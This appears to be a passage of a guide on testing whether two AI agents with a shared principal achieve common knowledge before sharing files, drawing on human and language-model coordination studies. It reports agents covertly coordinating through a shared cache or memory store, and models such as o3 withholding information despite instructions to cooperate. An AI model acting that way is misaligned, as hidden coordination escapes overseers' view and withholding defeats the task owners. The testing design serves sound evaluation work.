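Thomas gave these rounded rates in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, puts them at about 10%, just under half and about 90%. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports that the research consisted of four experiments with 1,033 people.

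The middle rates would give poor results in the file exchange. If two colleagues' agents each share independently with probability s, each gets 30s² − 20s on average. That is −2.5 at a rate of 50% and 4.7 at 85%. At 50%, one agent shares alone in half of the exchanges.

People also respond to what a partner believes about them. In *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, players were each labeled "low" or "high" trust based on their answers to questions. When players saw only their partner's label, 54% of low-trust players cooperated with a high-trust partner, but only 37% did when both players knew both labels. One explanation is that these low-trust players expected their label to make their partner less likely to cooperate. That expectation would have been right, because high-trust players cooperated with low-trust partners only about a third of the time.

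### Four conditions for A and B

The company adapts the butcher and baker experiment by running many exchanges, each with copies of A and B that remember nothing of earlier ones. The agents have the same principal and learn this in one of four ways.

| Condition | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|
| Private | they have the same principal | they have the same principal |
| One-way | they have the same principal, and B knows it | they have the same principal |
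| Two-way | they have the same principal, and B knows it | they have the same principal, and A knows it |
| Public | an announcement in a channel that both monitor | the same announcement |

Each private message also says that the company has sent the other agent a matching message, and that such messages arrive only 60% of the time. In the one-way condition, the matching message to B does not arrive.

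With the usual payoffs, the threshold for sharing is 2/3. In the first three conditions, each agent puts the chance that the other will share at 0.6 at most, as in the example of the lost directory notes, so both should withhold. Only the public announcement can make sharing worthwhile. "Never share" is still an equilibrium with the announcement, so the instructions in every condition should say that the company wants its agents to share whenever they can rely on each other.

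A has the same information in the one-way and two-way conditions, so its rate of sharing should be the same in both. A clear difference would mean that something else in the set-up was affecting A. The result for the pair can still differ. For example, if each agent shares once it knows that the other has a notice, both share in the two-way condition, but only A shares in the one-way condition.

Two more conditions help show which rule an agent follows. In one, the public announcement says the agents have different principals. In the other, it says they have the same principal, but A knows that B is offline and will not see the announcement before choosing. The table shows what A would do under four possible rules.

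| A's rule | Private | Two-way | Public | Public, different principals | Public, B offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share if B is likely enough to share | withholds | withholds | shares | withholds | withholds |
| Share with any known colleague | shares | shares | shares | withholds | shares |
| Share with a colleague that knows A is one | withholds | shares | shares | withholds | withholds |
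| Share after any public announcement | withholds | withholds | shares | shares | shares |

An agent that shares with a colleague only after an announcement both have heard would also match the first row, so the company should vary the payoffs too. If the possible loss is only 5, the threshold falls to 1/3, and an agent that follows the first rule should also share in the private condition, where its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. It should also share in that condition if the loss stays at 20 but messages arrive 90% of the time. An agent that still withholds in both cases is not weighing the probabilities and payoffs. An agent is therefore sensitive to common knowledge if it shares much more after the public announcement when the doubts should change its decision, and about equally in both conditions when they shouldn't.

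The company should also include runs in which an agent loses nothing by being the only one to share. If A still withholds from a known colleague, it has some reason other than the risk of sharing alone, and its behaviour at the usual stakes is weak evidence about common knowledge.

Hidden channels can spoil the private condition. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studies whether agents coordinate through a memory store that their instructions describe only as an aid to their own work. It also describes an incident in July 2026, reported by the evaluation organisation METR, in which agents found each other through a shared cache and acted together. A and B should therefore share no storage during the test except the public channel.

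With 100 independent runs per condition, the standard error of an agent's sharing rate is at most 5 percentage points. But unlike a sample of 100 different people, these runs show only how one model behaves with one set of instructions, so the company has to repeat the test with different wordings and with every model it plans to use.

### Asking agents about beliefs at several levels

The company can also ask the agents what they believe, as long as it asks in every condition. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) did this with people, who read about events such as a car crash and rated their confidence in statements about who knew what, with up to six levels of knowledge about knowledge. When two characters had seen the event together, participants were on average 87.7% confident that the characters knew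 of it and 72.5% confident in statements with six levels.

In a second study, participants watched videos in which two people each saw an event without knowing that the other had seen it. Participants should have given zero confidence to any statement that one person knew about the other's knowledge, but their average ratings were between 30% and 36%. A high rating after a public announcement is therefore weak evidence of common knowledge unless the same person or agent gives a much lower rating after a private notice.

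De Freitas and colleagues also point out that a public signal can produce coordination without any reasoning about beliefs. Corals, for instance, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. The condition in which B is offline is useful because an agent that merely reacts to the announcement would share even when B is offline.

The closest counterpart with language models appears to be *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026). Two players each have a persona and must choose the same word without communicating. The experimenters vary which player knows the other's persona. Suppose A plays a sailor and B a baker, and the choices include "anchor", "flour" and a neutral word. If A knows B's persona but B doesn't know A's, and both know this, both should choose "flour". If neither knows the other's persona, both should choose the neutral word, so each has to ignore its own persona.

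The file exchange needs the same skill, because A must not assume that B knows everything A knows. But in every condition of *Beyond Sally-Anne*, it is common knowledge who knows whose persona, so the game doesn't test whether an agent notices a missing level of knowledge, which A must do in the two-way condition.

In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Tianqi Song and colleagues propose an experiment that prompts agents to state one another's beliefs. The agents would work out the colour of a key and then unlock a door together. One group would chat freely, a second would have to state their own beliefs, and a third would also have to state what the other agents believed and acknowledge what they knew. Song and colleagues expect beliefs in the third group to agree at least 90% of the time, but they report no measured results.

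The design also has a weakness, because its last kind of prompt could raise the score without changing what the agents believe. A fact counts as approximate common knowledge if the agents' beliefs agree, the agents acknowledge each other's knowledge, and nobody changes their mind for three turns. The prompt asks for those acknowledgements directly. Even unlocking the door would not be independent evidence, because the agents may try it only after meeting these conditions.

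### Matching choices without communication

Several recent experiments test coordination without varying what the agents know about each other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were either to pick any answer, guess what somebody else would pick, or try to match a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

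The researchers scored agreement by multiplying the probability that two randomly chosen answers matched by the number of options. Answering at random gives a score of about 1. With five options, a score of 2 means that two answers match 40% of the time.

In the main comparison, seven open models scored higher than people when told simply to pick an answer, but their lead shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. The models matched one another under "pick" without trying to, so a test of A and B has to compare the two instructions. Only an increase in score from "pick" to "coordinate" could come from thinking about the partner.

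Longer reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification, then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. A test of A and B should therefore list "share" first in half the runs and "withhold" first in the other half. Giving the models a common rule for choosing helped more than extra reasoning. Asking them for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their scores to human level or above.

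Models from the same family matched more often, because their answers varied less. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites a similar finding by Hayler and colleagues that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. In an informal test, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, five models from different companies tried to match one another on 75 prompts. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 1.84 matches per prompt. A company that tests A only against a copy of A may therefore overestimate how well A will coordinate with another company's agent.

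### Correcting a shared error

Some tasks depend more directly on what each player expects the others to do. In Group Binary Search, each player chooses a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players cannot communicate or see each other's choices. After each round, they all learn either the direction of the error or exactly how far off the total was. If three players are 30 below the target, they reach it if each adds 10, but overshoot by 60 if each adds the full 30.

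*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people with four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Groups had 2 to 17 players and up to 15 rounds per game. The table shows the average number of rounds, counting unsolved games as 15. The "best single model" column gives the lowest average among seven combinations of model and prompt, a choice that favours the models.

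| Players and feedback | People | Best single model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3, exact error | 4.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| 2–3, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 4–7, exact error | 8.7 | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| 4–7, direction only | 10.8 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| 10–17, exact error | 11.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 10–17, direction only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 14.1 |

The best models were often as fast as people, but they coordinated differently. When a total was off by 100, groups of people changed it by about 77 on average, and groups of models by about 139. In the large groups, 19% of people kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, which left fewer players to adjust. No model did this. People also improved from game to game, while the models improved little or not at all.

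The models overreacted, as if each failed to account for the others also correcting the error. Yet their written reasoning often described what the other players might be doing, which shows why stated beliefs are weak evidence. The overreaction may also come from a tendency to change answers rather than from a missing belief. Maini and colleagues made another model, Qwen2.5-14B, change its answer less often by rewarding it for staying with the same number. Because all players always received the same feedback, the experiment cannot distinguish this tendency from a mistaken belief about the others.

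### Agreement by following the majority

Large groups of agents can agree without any beliefs about each other's beliefs. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options. They then repeatedly showed one agent the others' choices and asked it to choose again. Let m be the fraction of agents with the first option minus the fraction with the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

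P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority.

If 60 of 100 agents have the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.69, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the majority tends to shrink. The group can reach a consensus only if β is above 1.

For many models, β falls as the group grows, which limits the size of group that can reach a consensus. ScienceAlert, reporting on the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, gives limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, the largest tested, still reached a consensus. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. In its tests, a model read a 75–25 majority correctly at every group size but had more trouble detecting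 a narrow majority in a longer list.

These limits therefore concern how well a model reads a list of choices, not how many levels of belief it can handle. The agents saw the others' choices, got no reward for agreeing and all had the same kind of information. But A and B must choose before either sees the other's choice, so following a majority would not help them.

A group can agree on something that its members would not choose alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama agents choosing individually between the words "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight". Groups of six or more settled on "gay", according to *More different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, from City St George's. So if several agents agree that B is a colleague, that is not evidence that each has checked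 B.

### Withholding when sharing costs nothing

Agents may also withhold information when they have nothing to fear from each other. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*) gave ten copies of a model tasks that needed pieces of information held by other copies. An agent could send a piece without penalty and still keep it. A public directory showed who held what, and the researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Over 20 rounds, a simple program that always asked for information, answered requests and submitted tasks completed 204 tasks. The table gives results for five of the eight models as a percentage of that total.

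| Model | Normal conditions | Requests sent automatically | Requests answered automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The last two columns help to separate unwillingness from inability. When software answered every request, o3 did nearly as well as the simple program, so it could do its own part of the work. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it completed only 15.2%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information. That conclusion is less certain for o3-mini, which answered 94.6% of requests under normal conditions and may have behaved differently because of the switch to automatic requests.

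A small reward for each truthful answer helped the models that cooperated poorly, and explicit instructions to ask, answer and submit helped those that struggled with the task. Neither remedy gave the agents new information about each other's knowledge. If o3 withheld a file from a known colleague after a public announcement, the company could not conclude that o3 lacked the shared belief. The runs with no possible loss should reveal whether o3 withholds files for some other reason.

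### A checklist for a deployed pair

Before relying on A and B, the company should test their whole exchange, including the credential checks. The experiments used models older than the current ones, so their error rates are no substitute for testing A and B themselves.

| What to test | What to do | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | have outsiders approach with copied names, stolen tokens and valid credentials from other companies | how often A shares with an outsider |
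| False rejection | have genuine colleagues approach, some with newly renewed credentials | how often A turns a colleague away |
| One-sided sharing | run the four conditions with genuine colleagues | how often exactly one agent shares |
| A lost message | delete a notice or a reply | how often either agent breaks the rule for that case |
| A change of principal | move B to another client after the announcement | how many files either agent shares after the move |

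The acceptable false-acceptance rate, meaning the share of outsiders the check accepts, depends on how rare colleagues are. Suppose that 6% of the agents that contact A are colleagues, the check accepts 95% of them, and an accepted colleague shares 95% of the time. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the check accepts no more than about 2.6% of outsiders. If only 2% of contacts are colleagues, the limit is about 0.8%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the company would need about 115 attempts without a false acceptance in the first case and about 360 in the second. These results would cover only the kinds of attack the company tried, and a real impostor will look for others that work.

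When an agent wrongly rejects a colleague, it misses an opportunity, and the colleague may still share with it. If each agent's check accepts 95% of colleagues, errors are independent, and each agent shares whenever its check succeeds, then only one agent shares in 9.5% of encounters between colleagues. The company should therefore record what both agents did in each encounter, not just how often each agent shared.

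If the agents use a single notice without a reply, A should share after sending it, and B should withhold if it never arrives. The tester can delete the notice and check that B withholds. A will then share alone, which is the accepted risk of this procedure. In other runs, the tester can let the notice arrive and check that A doesn't wait for confirmation. If A waits, the agents are again relying on the acknowledgements that can prevent sharing altogether.

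The company should test the agents after B moves to another client, because A may still have the old announcement in memory. A should check B's current credential and refuse to share files. B needs the same test, because it may remember A as a colleague and send it the new client's files. The company should then move B back and see whether the two agents resume sharing after checking credentials again. Otherwise, an agent that permanently refuses to share with anyone who has changed principals would pass.
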